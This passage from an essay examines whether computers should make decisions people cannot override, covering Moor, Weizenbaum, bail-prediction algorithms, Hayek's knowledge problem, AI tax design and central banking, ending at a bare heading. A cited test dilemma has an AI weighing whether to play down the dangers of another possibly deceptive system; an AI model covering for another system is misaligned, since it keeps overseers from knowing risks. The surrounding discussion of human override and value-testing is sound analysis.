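The rule he found most reasonable was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. As a counterexample, he imagined computer-driven cars that greatly reduced deaths, in a world where accidents soared whenever passengers took the controls. It would then be better to lock the passengers out. The example is persuasive about passengers, but it doesn't show that a legislature should be unable to take the cars off the road.

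Moor concluded that people should judge computer decisions by their results, asking in each situation whether a computer would serve human goals better than a person. His one permanent prohibition was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. He reasoned that the test could not apply to such a choice, because there are no further goals to judge it by, and that a computer free to make it might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

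### From the clinic to the ministry

In his medical example, Moor describes a computer that makes diagnoses and *suggestions* for treatment, then concludes that computers should be allowed to *decide*. Lives saved by good suggestions are a reason to listen to the computer, but they justify giving it the final say only if doctors who can reject its suggestions judge them so badly that patients die. That may happen, but it needs separate evidence.

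The example also has features that government often lacks. Doctor and patient usually share the goal of keeping the patient alive, survival is fairly easy to observe, and a patient who dislikes the plan can refuse it. In *Computing Machinery and Morality*, Whitby (2007) groups software that advises on patient care with software that advises on entitlement to benefits, as two cases in which AI deals with moral questions. The two cases raise similar questions, but the answers can differ even within a single benefits office. There is a clear standard for whether a claimant worked enough weeks, if the records are good. The standard for whether she had a good reason for leaving her last job is less clear, and software would have to give reasons that a tribunal could examine. How generous the benefit should be depends on priorities, which Moor wants people to settle.

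Moor thought his prohibition would leave computers plenty to do, since basic goals rarely change. Goals like health and happiness do rarely change, but he also included the priorities among them, which governments revise every year. Moving a billion pounds from schools to hospitals changes how much of one the country will give up for the other, even if everyone still favours both. Read strictly, the prohibition covers much of what a finance minister does. If it protects only the list of goals, a computer could write the whole budget as long as it kept health and education on the list. Moor never chose between these readings, and what his paper implies about government depends on which one is right.

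Moor thought that computers might one day make the major decisions about how society operates, and that human life might be much better as a result, but he worried about responsibility. In the same year, a slide in an IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), stated that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Moor agreed that computers can't be held accountable, remarking that nobody can sue one. But he thought people could still delegate a decision to a computer if they kept asking how its competence had been demonstrated and why it was a better choice than a person.

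He expected economic pressure to discourage those questions. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only listed the 20% of staff with the least seniority. The managers had chosen the size of the cut and the rule for making it. The clear standard for the computer's task of picking names would hide the managers' larger decision.

### Weizenbaum's objection

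Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw a future in automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. He granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some might be correct, but said they would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought computers were outsiders to human affairs, as people can be outsiders to another culture.

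Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may know more about an infection than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never gets infected may still choose the right antibiotic. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous. If it means the machine's internal workings, Weizenbaum had not shown why they should matter when the results are good. If it means the reasons a computer could give, Moor could imagine excellent ones, such as detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice. He said that such a computer might never exist, but that nothing makes it impossible.

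This reply deals well with the charge of incompetence, but Weizenbaum had already allowed that the decisions might be correct. An old puzzle in the law of evidence suggests he was right that correctness is not always enough. Suppose 1,000 people are in a stadium and only ten bought tickets. Each spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in, so a court that fined one at random would very probably fine a guilty person. Most people would still think the fine unjust, because the court has learned nothing about that spectator in particular.

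But the puzzle is an objection to a kind of evidence, whoever uses it. A human judge who fined people by that arithmetic would be just as wrong, while a computer that checked whether this spectator had a ticket would be doing nothing objectionable. To rule out all computers, Weizenbaum needed to show that they can never have an acceptable basis for a judgment, but in the passage Moor quotes he mostly asserts it. Elsewhere in the book he gave a more modest reason, that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, which would justify a limit only while it remains true.

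Some later writers have tried to supply the missing step. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that a computer cannot grasp the full weight of moral reasons, because it has never felt pain and has no conscious life to lose. Its decisions might be no worse than a person's, but they would differ in nature, since only a moral agent can wrong someone. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that conscience makes people spend time on decisions with moral weight, and that offloading those decisions to a machine that feels nothing "seems like cheating".

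The point about conscience is partly empirical, and it doesn't favour every human official. A caseworker with four hundred files to clear has no time to consult her conscience. As for being wronged, a claimant whom software unfairly cuts off can still say that the agency wronged her, because people there chose the software. These arguments strongly support keeping a responsible person behind each decision, but they give less support to the claim that this person must make every decision personally.

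### Johnson's objection

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology at the University of Virginia, raises a different objection to Moor's rule that computers should never choose human values and goals. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) suggests that "this is not possible" because of what values are and how they are intertwined with computer decisions. She could mean that nobody can follow the rule, since every computer decision already involves values, or that nobody can break it, since computers cannot choose values.

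An earlier paper, *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024), gives some support to both readings. It discusses a social network advertisement for jobs in science and technology that the advertiser designed to be gender-neutral. Each time a user opened a page, software auctioned the advertising space based on advertisers' bids and how likely the user was to click. Companies selling products pay extra to reach young women, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more, and fewer women than men saw it. This resulted from a cost-saving rule operating in a market where other people had their own preferences, although no person or program had the goal of hiding science jobs from women.

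Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that people attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about, and that the values are not in the code. One of their examples is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. If attackers find a tactic that defeats it, it stops protecting Israeli lives even though its software hasn't changed. The meaning of values also changes over time. They write that respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to obtain informed consent before using patients in experiments.

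*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) takes the opposite view. It grants that a cash machine behaves honestly without having honesty built into it as a value, but holds that if an artificial agent's goal causes it to choose reliably in line with some moral value, that value is part of how the agent decides. Much of this disagreement is about what it means for a value to be "in" a system. Both sides can accept that the auction's designers could have made it count how many women saw the advertisement, but only if they had known about the problem. Koenig and Rone (2026) observe in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?* that values frequently enter AI systems unintentionally and at different stages of development and use, so often nobody knows about such problems.

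So Moor's rule fails if it means that no computer decision may involve a value choice that a person has not already made. A weaker rule is still defensible, under which people must be able to find out and change the priorities that a system's decisions imply, and must keep the authority to settle them. This rule would not have prevented the skewed advertising, but it would have required someone to look for the skew and decide whether reaching women equally was worth the higher price. Governments already use something like it when they give a central bank an inflation target and let it choose the interest rate.

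General-purpose AI systems make even this weaker rule hard to follow. An essay from the Prindle Institute quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules". That may be sensible for an assistant facing unforeseen situations, but a ministry that let such a system settle cases would also hand over some of the weighing of values, and officials might never notice. Testing offers partial help. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) describes a method for inferring a model's priorities among values from its choices in dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system must decide whether to play down the dangers of another system that may be deceiving people but is also helping those in need. Officials could test a model on dilemmas from their own caseload, though it might choose differently on real claims.

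Some people would object that any version of the rule is too strict. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine able to make moral judgments would hold itself to a standard independent of its own motives and of ours. This could be an advantage, since the people in charge may have terrible goals. A system bound to the priorities of an American state government in 1850 would have helped to enforce slavery. Moor's rule can accommodate much of this objection, because it restricts what a computer may decide but not what it may advise. A system could tell a government that its goals are monstrous, and perhaps refuse to help, without having the power to impose better ones. Anyone who wants it to have that power needs a way to tell a machine with better values from one that is confidently wrong, and any standard for doing so is very vague.

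### Bail as a test case

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. When researchers collected data for the best-known study of these decisions, New York law directed judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Predicting this seems as easy to check as predicting the horse races in Moor's example, because a released defendant either turns up or doesn't.

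For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to estimate the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if judges had released the people with the lowest predicted risk.

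The main difficulty was missing outcomes. A jailed defendant cannot skip a hearing, so nobody knows what he would have done if released, and the defendants judges release are not a fair sample. Judges see things that are not in the data, such as whether a defendant's family has come to court. Suppose that among young men with identical records, judges release those who have relatives present and jail the others. The algorithm would learn only from the first group and might wrongly rate the others as just as safe.

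The researchers partly solved this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that chance largely determined which judge each defendant got. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm can pick out the ten with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. The researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved after release, so they can compare their missed hearings with those of the 80 the strict judge released. This method can only test the effect of making a lenient judge stricter. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar defendants who had been released, and then check how much the results depended on the assumption that the two groups would behave alike.

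In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means failure to appear in court, but the study also reported reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. It found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These large effects are good evidence that the judges were often poor forecasters.

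These results are weaker evidence that the algorithm would make better bail decisions, because missed hearings are only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. Forgetting a court date and fleeing the state both count as failures to appear. The measure also leaves out the job or home a defendant may lose while in jail, the effects on any children, and an unconvicted person's claim to be free. The researchers recognised this problem and insisted on specifying everything a judge might be trying to achieve before comparing the judge with a machine.

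The two headline results come from the same predictions, and choosing between them is a matter of priorities. Let *p* be a defendant's probability of missing court if released, *L* the harm done by a missed hearing, and *C* the harm done by keeping someone in jail until trial. Releasing the defendant costs *p* × *L* on average, while jailing costs *C*, so a court that cares only about these two harms should jail someone when

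*p* > *C* / *L*.

A court that jails everyone above a 50% risk is treating a missed hearing as twice as harmful as a stay in jail. If jail is the greater harm, *C* / *L* is more than one, and the court should jail nobody to prevent missed hearings, however good the predictions. Machine learning can improve the estimate of *p*, but it cannot find *C* / *L* in a record of who came to court, so a legislature following Moor would have to state its priorities.

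Later research has strengthened the case against judges as forecasters. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, so some judges apparently know something useful that is missing from the data. A judge who releases a high-risk father because his children have nobody else will look like a bad forecaster even if her decision is defensible. Such decisions could explain some of the poor results, but probably not all of them.

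Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, developed a way to measure discrimination despite the missing outcomes. Using New York data, they found that a machine-learning algorithm recommended release less often for Black defendants than for white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave before trial, even though race was not among its inputs. This is compatible with the 2018 study, which compared an algorithm with judges, because an algorithm can treat Black defendants better than judges do and still treat them worse than equally risky white defendants.

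The algorithms courts use may also perform much worse than the ones researchers build. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 undisclosed variables, has informed decisions about more than a million defendants but predicts reoffending no better than online workers with little or no experience of the task. The paper describes an alternative that uses a few informative facts about a defendant and rounds their weights, giving up some precision in the hope of predicting better. If such a short list works about as well, courts have little reason to accept a secret formula.

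Software that predicts court rulings has a proxy problem too. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* describes a system that forecasts, with 79% accuracy, whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation of certain rights. This accuracy is easy to check, since the court either finds a violation or doesn't, but it only measures agreement with the court. Lawyers often think the court was wrong, and a system with 100% accuracy would repeat every mistake the judges made. Such a system could be very useful to someone deciding whether to bring a case, but its accuracy would not be evidence that it could decide cases justly.

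### Limits that better machines would not remove

The economist Daniel Susskind warns against basing limits on what machines cannot do, because machines keep taking over tasks once thought beyond them, a process he calls "task encroachment". Economists used to think that machines could take over routine tasks, which people can spell out as rules, but not tasks such as medical diagnosis, which depend on judgment nobody can put into words. Researchers then built systems that diagnose by finding patterns in thousands of earlier images, without trying to copy a doctor's judgment. Susskind thinks empathy may also fail as a barrier, since a taxpayer who once valued a friendly accountant may mainly have wanted a correct tax return.

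Susskind expects some limits to survive even if machines do every economically useful task better than people. One limit is taste: chess programs beat every human player, but people still prefer to watch humans play. Tastes can change, though, and few patients would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better machines became. Other limits are moral, and apply where people believe that a human *ought* to do something, such as sentence a criminal. Susskind thinks a moral limit is weaker if the argument for it depends at all on results, because some level of machine performance must then be good enough to outweigh it. If the argument rests entirely on how the decision is made, the limit can hold whatever machines achieve, although he suspects that its defenders will find this harder to maintain as the results improve.

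On this account, Moor's position fails as machines improve, except for his rule about goals. Weizenbaum's absolute version still holds, but his modest version, about wisdom, holds only as long as machines lack wisdom. Susskind's claim about results is too hasty, however, because the benefits of automating a particular decision can be limited. A perfect bail algorithm could at best prevent every missed hearing and every needless stay in jail, and someone might give those benefits full weight and still care more about having a human judge.

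A machine's record can show that its results are extraordinary if the standard for judging them is clear. If the standard is fuzzy, somebody has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can add up the results, just as the bail formula needs a value for a stay in jail. A system could estimate that value, perhaps very well, from surveys or past rulings. Moor's rule permits this because the system would be reporting what people care about. But somebody would still have to decide that a survey, rather than a legislative vote, should settle how many people go to jail.

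## Automating economic management

Managing the economy can mean three different jobs. Forecasters estimate what will happen to prices, employment or tax revenue. A central bank or finance ministry sets a policy instrument, such as an interest rate or a tax, and leaves millions of people to react to it. A planner allocates goods, for example by deciding which factories get steel. An official can ignore a forecast, but a borrower has to take interest rates into account, and under full planning a factory could get steel only from the planner.

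Of the three jobs AI might do in economic management, forecasting is the easiest to check, because an inflation forecast can be compared with the actual figure a few months later. According to Boettke and Giguère in *Markets and Machines*, the complexity scientist Doyne Farmer thinks that data from every business on Earth could produce forecasts "of unprecedented clarity". He may be right, and testing this wouldn't require giving a computer any power. The AI finance ministers in Amodei's essay would go further and help choose policy instruments. Allocating resources is the most ambitious job, and economists have argued for a century about whether any central authority could do it.

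### Hayek on scattered knowledge

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state, with no market in machines and materials, would have no real prices for them, so its planners couldn't tell efficient production methods from wasteful ones. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when stocks piled up.

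Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that if someone knew everybody's preferences and every available resource, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. He objected that nobody ever has this information. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as a machine standing idle or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such facts because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and the facts may be out of date by the time a planner reads them.

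Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. Few of them know which of the two happened, and they don't need to.

The tin example shows how little buyers and sellers need to know for a market to work. It doesn't show that a central authority could never collect the knowledge, and Hayek called it "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information could reach the same result. His later work on competition as a "discovery procedure" supports a stronger claim, which is central to Boettke and Giguère's case. They argue that trading produces prices, and that the knowledge in a price would never exist without the bargaining. For example, a family may not know what it would pay for a heat pump until its house is cold and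 it has two quotes to compare.

Better sensors and more data help AI manage an economy if the knowledge it needs exists but is scattered, and help much less if people produce that knowledge only by trading.

### Lange's computer

Lange returned to the question in a 1967 essay. He said that if he were writing his old reply again, he would put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second.

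A tiny economy shows what he meant. Suppose that making a unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity, and making a unit of electricity takes a fifth of a unit of steel. Households want 80 units of steel and 50 of electricity. The planner has to find total outputs that satisfy

steel = 80 + 0.2 × electricity

electricity = 50 + 0.5 × steel

and the answer is 100 of each. A real economy has millions of such equations, but they have the same form.

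Lange regarded the market as an old-fashioned device for solving the equations that balance supply and demand. It worked slowly, it overshot, and every price change along the way made some people richer and others poorer. He didn't want to abolish it, because some problems might be too big for any computer and people in socialist countries already bought their consumer goods in shops. He thought computers had their main advantage in planning long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and a large investment changes those conditions. Planners could instead calculate future "shadow prices", which measure how much a little more of a scarce resource would help the plan.

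Lange's confidence in computers now looks justified. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning, reports that even opponents of planning now accept that computation isn't the obstacle. It also concedes that the argument about knowledge is "still very valid", because a planner would not know what to compute. In the steel example, any laptop can calculate the two 100s, but it is hard to obtain the 0.2, 0.5, 80 and 50 and keep them up to date.

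People may have reasons to hide what they know from a planner. A steelworks manager who finds a way to use less electricity may keep quiet if she expects the planner to cut her allowance. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, lists truthful reporting and the gaming of metrics among the serious problems of planning by AI. A more capable planner may catch more lies, but it needs more surveillance to do so.

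### What Chile built

Salvador Allende's government started Chile's Project Cybersyn in 1971 with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. They built a telex network that linked state-owned firms to Santiago, software that picked out unusual production figures, and an operations room that never went into regular use. A simulator of the whole economy remained experimental, although the project is sometimes described in this debate as a computer that ran a national economy. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find vehicles and direct supplies. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

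*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes Chile's Cybersyn as a feedback system in which people still made the decisions. Its use during the 1972 truckers' strike is decent evidence that fast reporting helps officials in an emergency. It provides little evidence about replacing markets, because Cybersyn never replaced them.

Fernández Salguero also simulated the contest, giving a computational planner and an artificial market the same 150-sector economies. The planner won every time. Its average welfare-loss score in the main runs was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. Fernández Salguero is unusually frank about the reasons. The planner could use the table of which industries supply which, while the simulated firms couldn't. About 41% of sectors in a typical run had no firms. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at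 zero. The result shows that the code works, and perhaps also that the designer of such a contest can easily determine the outcome in advance.

### Whether AI changes the answer

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the most careful argument that AI weakens Hayek's case. It models a firm with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés, to determine whether headquarters or the managers should own equipment such as the ovens. A manager who owns the ovens could run the café without headquarters, and so has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

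If she can't pass this knowledge on, the ovens are useless to headquarters without her, so taking them away weakens her incentive and gains nothing. This is a simple case of Hayek's conclusion. But if AI turns what she knows into data that headquarters can own, centralising may be worthwhile, provided the cafés gain enough from coordination.

Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value, measured without coordination, that she could achieve alone. There are *N* cafés, and headquarters can keep track of *K* of them. In the model, central ownership is certain to do better when

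λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α = 0.2. If headquarters can follow only 20 of them, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable before the formula guarantees that centralising is better. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, coordination only has to make effort slightly more than 1.2 times as valuable.

Retailers were using technology to centralize decisions long before ChatGPT. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its head office decided what each one stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. They don't claim that AI caused this, and they acknowledge that past trends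 may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

The examples are good evidence that a head office can absorb a lot of local knowledge. But Walmart still buys from suppliers who could sell elsewhere, and it learns that it has stocked the wrong goods when customers go to a rival. Its planning depends on prices produced by other people's trading, which an authority planning the entire economy would not have. Goldfarb's comment on the chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, raises "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, but the problem seems more serious than that.

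Goldfarb also thinks AI could have the opposite effect. Head offices have tacit knowledge too, about marketing and supply chains, while much of what a franchisee does is already written down in a manual. If AI can supply the head office's skills at low cost, a café owner may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but expect the centre to keep its advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another. The outcome probably depends on whose knowledge AI can copy more cheaply and on who controls the models, and retail figures from before 2020 can't settle either point.

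Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worries about who controls AI. In a column that Khaleej Times reprinted, he doubts that even an all-powerful language model could cope with the kind of knowledge Hayek described. But he also asks whether markets will keep information dispersed when a few very large companies are building the AI that people consult. This worry applies even without central planning. Some AI companies also invoke Hayek. DBx (2026), a blogger at Café Hayek, quotes a newspaper report in which the company Thinking Machines argues that gathering knowledge for "a centralized intelligence" runs into the same trouble as central planning.

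Electricity markets show how much economic management a computer can do when people still supply the information. In much of the United States, power companies submit offers to a grid operator, whose software works out which plants should run and calculates prices every few minutes. The equations resemble those Oskar Lange wanted computers to solve for a planned economy. But the offers come from companies with money at stake, which don't always bid fairly. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle allegations that its energy unit had manipulated power markets in California and the Midwest through bids that the software processed as designed.

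The discovery argument is therefore strongest against replacing markets in new products and investment, where nobody yet knows what people want or what will work. It is much weaker against using AI to schedule power stations or fill warehouse shelves. A planner could try to discover demand for new products by offering them at various prices and watching what sold, but this would recreate much of the market.

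### Learning a tax schedule

A government that sets taxes leaves trading to others, so it avoids most of Hayek's objection. The best-known attempt to let AI design a tax is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2020.

The simulated workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some earn more per house than others. All of them dislike effort, and each extra coin matters less to them as they get richer. They learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that leave them better off. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The problem is hard because the planner is learning too, and the workers change their behaviour whenever it changes the tax.

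In the main experiments the planner tried to maximise

equality × productivity

where productivity is total income and equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the money, to 1, when everyone has the same. Its tax schedules scored 16% better than the best of the alternatives, which included a well-known formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low incomes, and the planner's schedules held up well against this. When the researchers tried a learned schedule on people recruited online, though, it balanced equality and productivity only about as well as the Saez formula did.

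Scoring a tax policy by multiplying income by equality is a political choice. Suppose one tax produces an income of 100 with equality of 0.5, and another produces 80 with equality of 0.7. The planner scores them at 50 and 56 and picks the second. If the researchers had used the square root of equality, giving it less weight, the scores would have been about 71 and 67, and the planner would have picked the first. Training cannot determine which formula the planner should use.

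The original simulated economy had four workers and no employers, banks or inheritance, and nobody could emigrate or lobby the planner. Later simulations are much larger. TaxAI (2023) can include up to 10,000 households, and the LLM Economist (2025) uses language models to simulate workers with backgrounds drawn from American census data. Larger simulations can include more ways of avoiding a tax, but they must still accurately model how real people would respond.

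In a 2022 DeepMind experiment, researchers trained a system to divide the proceeds of an investment game in whatever way would win the players' votes. Human players preferred its scheme to several alternatives. Using votes as the objective improves on a formula chosen by researchers because it relies on the players' own judgment. But it also builds in majority rule, so a majority can vote to redistribute a minority's money.

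### One set of figures, two interest rates

Interest rates offer a simpler test, because economists have had a formula for them since 1993. John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, proposed a rule that roughly matched what the US Federal Reserve had been doing. In general form it is

rate = neutral real rate + inflation + *a* × (inflation − target) + *b* × output gap.

The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. Suppose that the neutral rate is 1, inflation is 4, the target is 2, the gap is −3 and *a* is 0.5. Inflation is too high, which calls for a higher rate, and the economy is weak, which calls for a lower one. The rule gives

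rate = 1 + 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 3*b* = 6 − 3*b*.

With the same data, the rate is 4.5% if *b*, the weight on output, is 0.5, as in Taylor's original version, and 3% if *b* is 1, as in a common later version. On a variable-rate loan of 200,000, the difference is about 3,000 a year in interest.

It is tempting to call *b* a pure value choice, a measure of how much the bank cares about jobs. But a bank that cared only about inflation would still cut rates in a slump, because a weak economy tends to pull inflation down later. A stripped-down version of a standard model helps to separate the two. Suppose that:

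- a fraction *m* of this year's output gap carries over into next year;
- each point of interest above neutral lowers next year's gap by *s* points;
- each point of output gap adds *k* points to next year's inflation;
- the bank will accept *c* points of lost output next year for each point by which it then expects inflation to exceed the target.

Working backwards to the interest rate that achieves this gives

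*a* = *c* / *s* and *b* = (*m* + *c* × *k*) / *s*.

With *c* = 0.5, *s* = 1, *k* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.3, both weights are 0.5 and the rate is 4.5%. If *m* is instead 0.8, because slumps last longer than the bank had thought, the weight on output rises to 1 and the rate falls to 3%. Two economists with identical priorities could therefore disagree about the rate by 1.5 percentage points over a purely technical question.

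The value choice is mostly in *c*. A bank more worried about jobs might halve *c* to 0.25. Then *a* falls to 0.25, *b* falls to 0.4, and the rate is 4.3%. The weight on output, *b*, falls even though the bank cares more about output, because part of that weight was there to control inflation. Since *b* is both a technical estimate and a value choice, nobody can infer the bank's priorities from it alone.

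Machine learning could plausibly improve the estimates of *m*, *s* and *k*. Under Moor's rule about goals, people would have to choose *c*. At present they often choose it without saying so. American law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. A system trained to imitate past decisions would learn the trade-off that earlier officials made, even if no legislature had approved it.

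The output gap is an estimate as well, because nobody can observe how much an economy could sustainably produce. Athanasios Orphanides, an economist who later ran Cyprus's central bank, found that American officials in the 1970s badly overestimated this capacity, so a Taylor rule using the figures available at the time would not have prevented that decade's inflation. If the gap in the example is really −1, the first rule should give 5.5% and the second 5%. The second rule is off by two points because it gives more weight to the mistaken estimate.

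### What central banks let AI do

Central banks have mostly kept AI to research and forecasting. Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy. Economists at the European Central Bank reported the same year that they could improve estimates of current economic growth by having ChatGPT score the text of business surveys. Finance ministries have been similarly cautious. Australia's Treasury gave about 200 staff an AI assistant in 2024 and concluded in an evaluation published in 2025 that the tool was most useful for basic work such as summarising documents and drafting minutes.

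Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair (2025) simulated a meeting of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, with language models playing its members. When they added political pressure to the scenario, the simulated members disagreed more. This was only a simulation, but it suggests that software may not be immune to politics.

One objection to going further is that many institutions might make the same mistake at once. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that if financial firms rely on similar AI models, a shared flaw could lead them to take the same positions and then react alike in a crisis. If ten banks each have a 5% chance of badly misjudging a risk, the chance that all ten do so together is about one in ten trillion if their errors are independent, but one in twenty if they all follow the same model. Central banks that shared a model would have the same problem. They can also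 make the same mistake without AI. In 2021, many of them reasoned in similar ways and wrongly concluded that rising inflation would soon pass.

Another objection is that people adapt to a rule once they know it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships found in past data may break down when a government starts to rely on them. A model trained on years when a committee set interest rates might predict badly once the model was setting them. An essay from the University at Buffalo argues that an AI economic planner would face a related problem, since it would have to predict other AI systems that were trying to predict it. Central banks already face a small version of this problem when they set interest rates, because traders bet on what the bank will do and the bank looks at market prices when it decides.

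But adaptation can also make a central bank's job easier. If workers and firms believe that the bank will bring inflation back to 2%, they set wages and prices accordingly, which helps the bank meet its target. Central banks publish their targets partly for this reason. Adaptation is most dangerous when people can easily influence the data the system uses. A trader might well move the price of a thinly traded bond or flood the internet with gloomy business news, but could not control national inflation. Keeping the formula secret would make such manipulation harder, but it would also stop the public from checking whether the bank had followed it.

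### The precedent of independent central banks

A defender of automation can reply that democracies already let unelected experts set interest rates, and that voters who accept this have little reason to object to software that does the job better. The usual argument for central bank independence is that politicians have a reason to cut rates before an election and deal with the inflation later, so they should leave the decision to officials with long terms who can resist. This argument seems to favour software too, since software never stands for election. Milton Friedman, who wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate, liked to say that a computer could replace the Federal Reserve.

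Independent central banks show that elected governments can delegate a powerful decision without giving up democracy, but these governments delegate it on quite strict terms. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England's nine-member committee chooses the interest rate. The Bank publishes how each member voted. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. The Treasury can take the decision back in extreme circumstances, though it has never done so.

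Software could meet some of these terms by publishing its formula and estimates, which would be more informative than most minutes. Somebody would still have to sign the letter, and would need to understand the decision well enough to defend or reverse it. A simple Taylor rule easily meets this condition, but a large neural network might not, even if it set better rates.

The precedent is also less settled than the reply implies. After 2008, central banks bought huge amounts of government bonds, which tended to raise the value of assets that richer people own. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has argued that unelected officials should get such powers only for goals that legislators can state clearly, and should not make big choices about who gains and who loses. On that view, the precedent might cover software that moves one interest rate towards a target set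 by elected politicians, but it would not cover the AI Economist, which is designed to set how much tax different people pay.

Governments seem to set about the same limit on what they delegate to human experts. Congress still writes the tax code, although Alan Blinder, a recent vice chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested in 1997 that tax policy, like monetary policy, might be made by an independent body, since politicians are at least as short-sighted about taxes as about interest rates.

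## Authority over people

Adults who understand their situation can usually refuse medical treatment, even if it would save their lives. Because quarantine and compulsory psychiatric care are exceptions, they come with hearings and time limits. People cannot refuse a law, a tax or a prison sentence in the same way. They can appeal, protest or vote for another party, but officials may use force to carry out the decision while it stands.

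### Consent and compulsion

A patient's right to refuse treatment prevents some errors from doing harm. Suppose a program recommends an operation to 1,000 people, and it is the wrong choice for 100 of them because of something the program doesn't know. One is a pianist who would rather keep the feeling in her fingers than gain two years of life. If 60 of the 100 realise this and refuse, the program harms 40 people. A compulsory program with the same accuracy would harm all 100. Refusal also does harm, since some of the other 900 will turn down an operation they need, and a very accurate program might do more good if nobody could refuse it.

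Most people would object to a forced operation, even by a skilled surgeon, because skill alone does not give the surgeon permission to operate. The patient's consent does. The political philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who claim power because of their knowledge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

To test legitimacy, we ask Estlund's question of anyone, or anything, with power over people. Answerability is a separate test, which requires an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences. A general who seizes power, signs all his orders and later stands trial for them is answerable but not legitimate. If a properly elected government hides which official cut off a pension, it is legitimate but hard to hold answerable.

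Better outcomes can justify offering a diagnostic program in a clinic, because each patient can decide whether to rely on it. They justify a compulsory decision only if good results are enough to create authority, or if the people bound by the decision have authorised it. In a democracy, people usually give that authorisation by electing a parliament that passes a law. Several philosophers and lawyers have argued that a parliament could not legitimately hand some decisions to software.

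### Rule by systems nobody can follow

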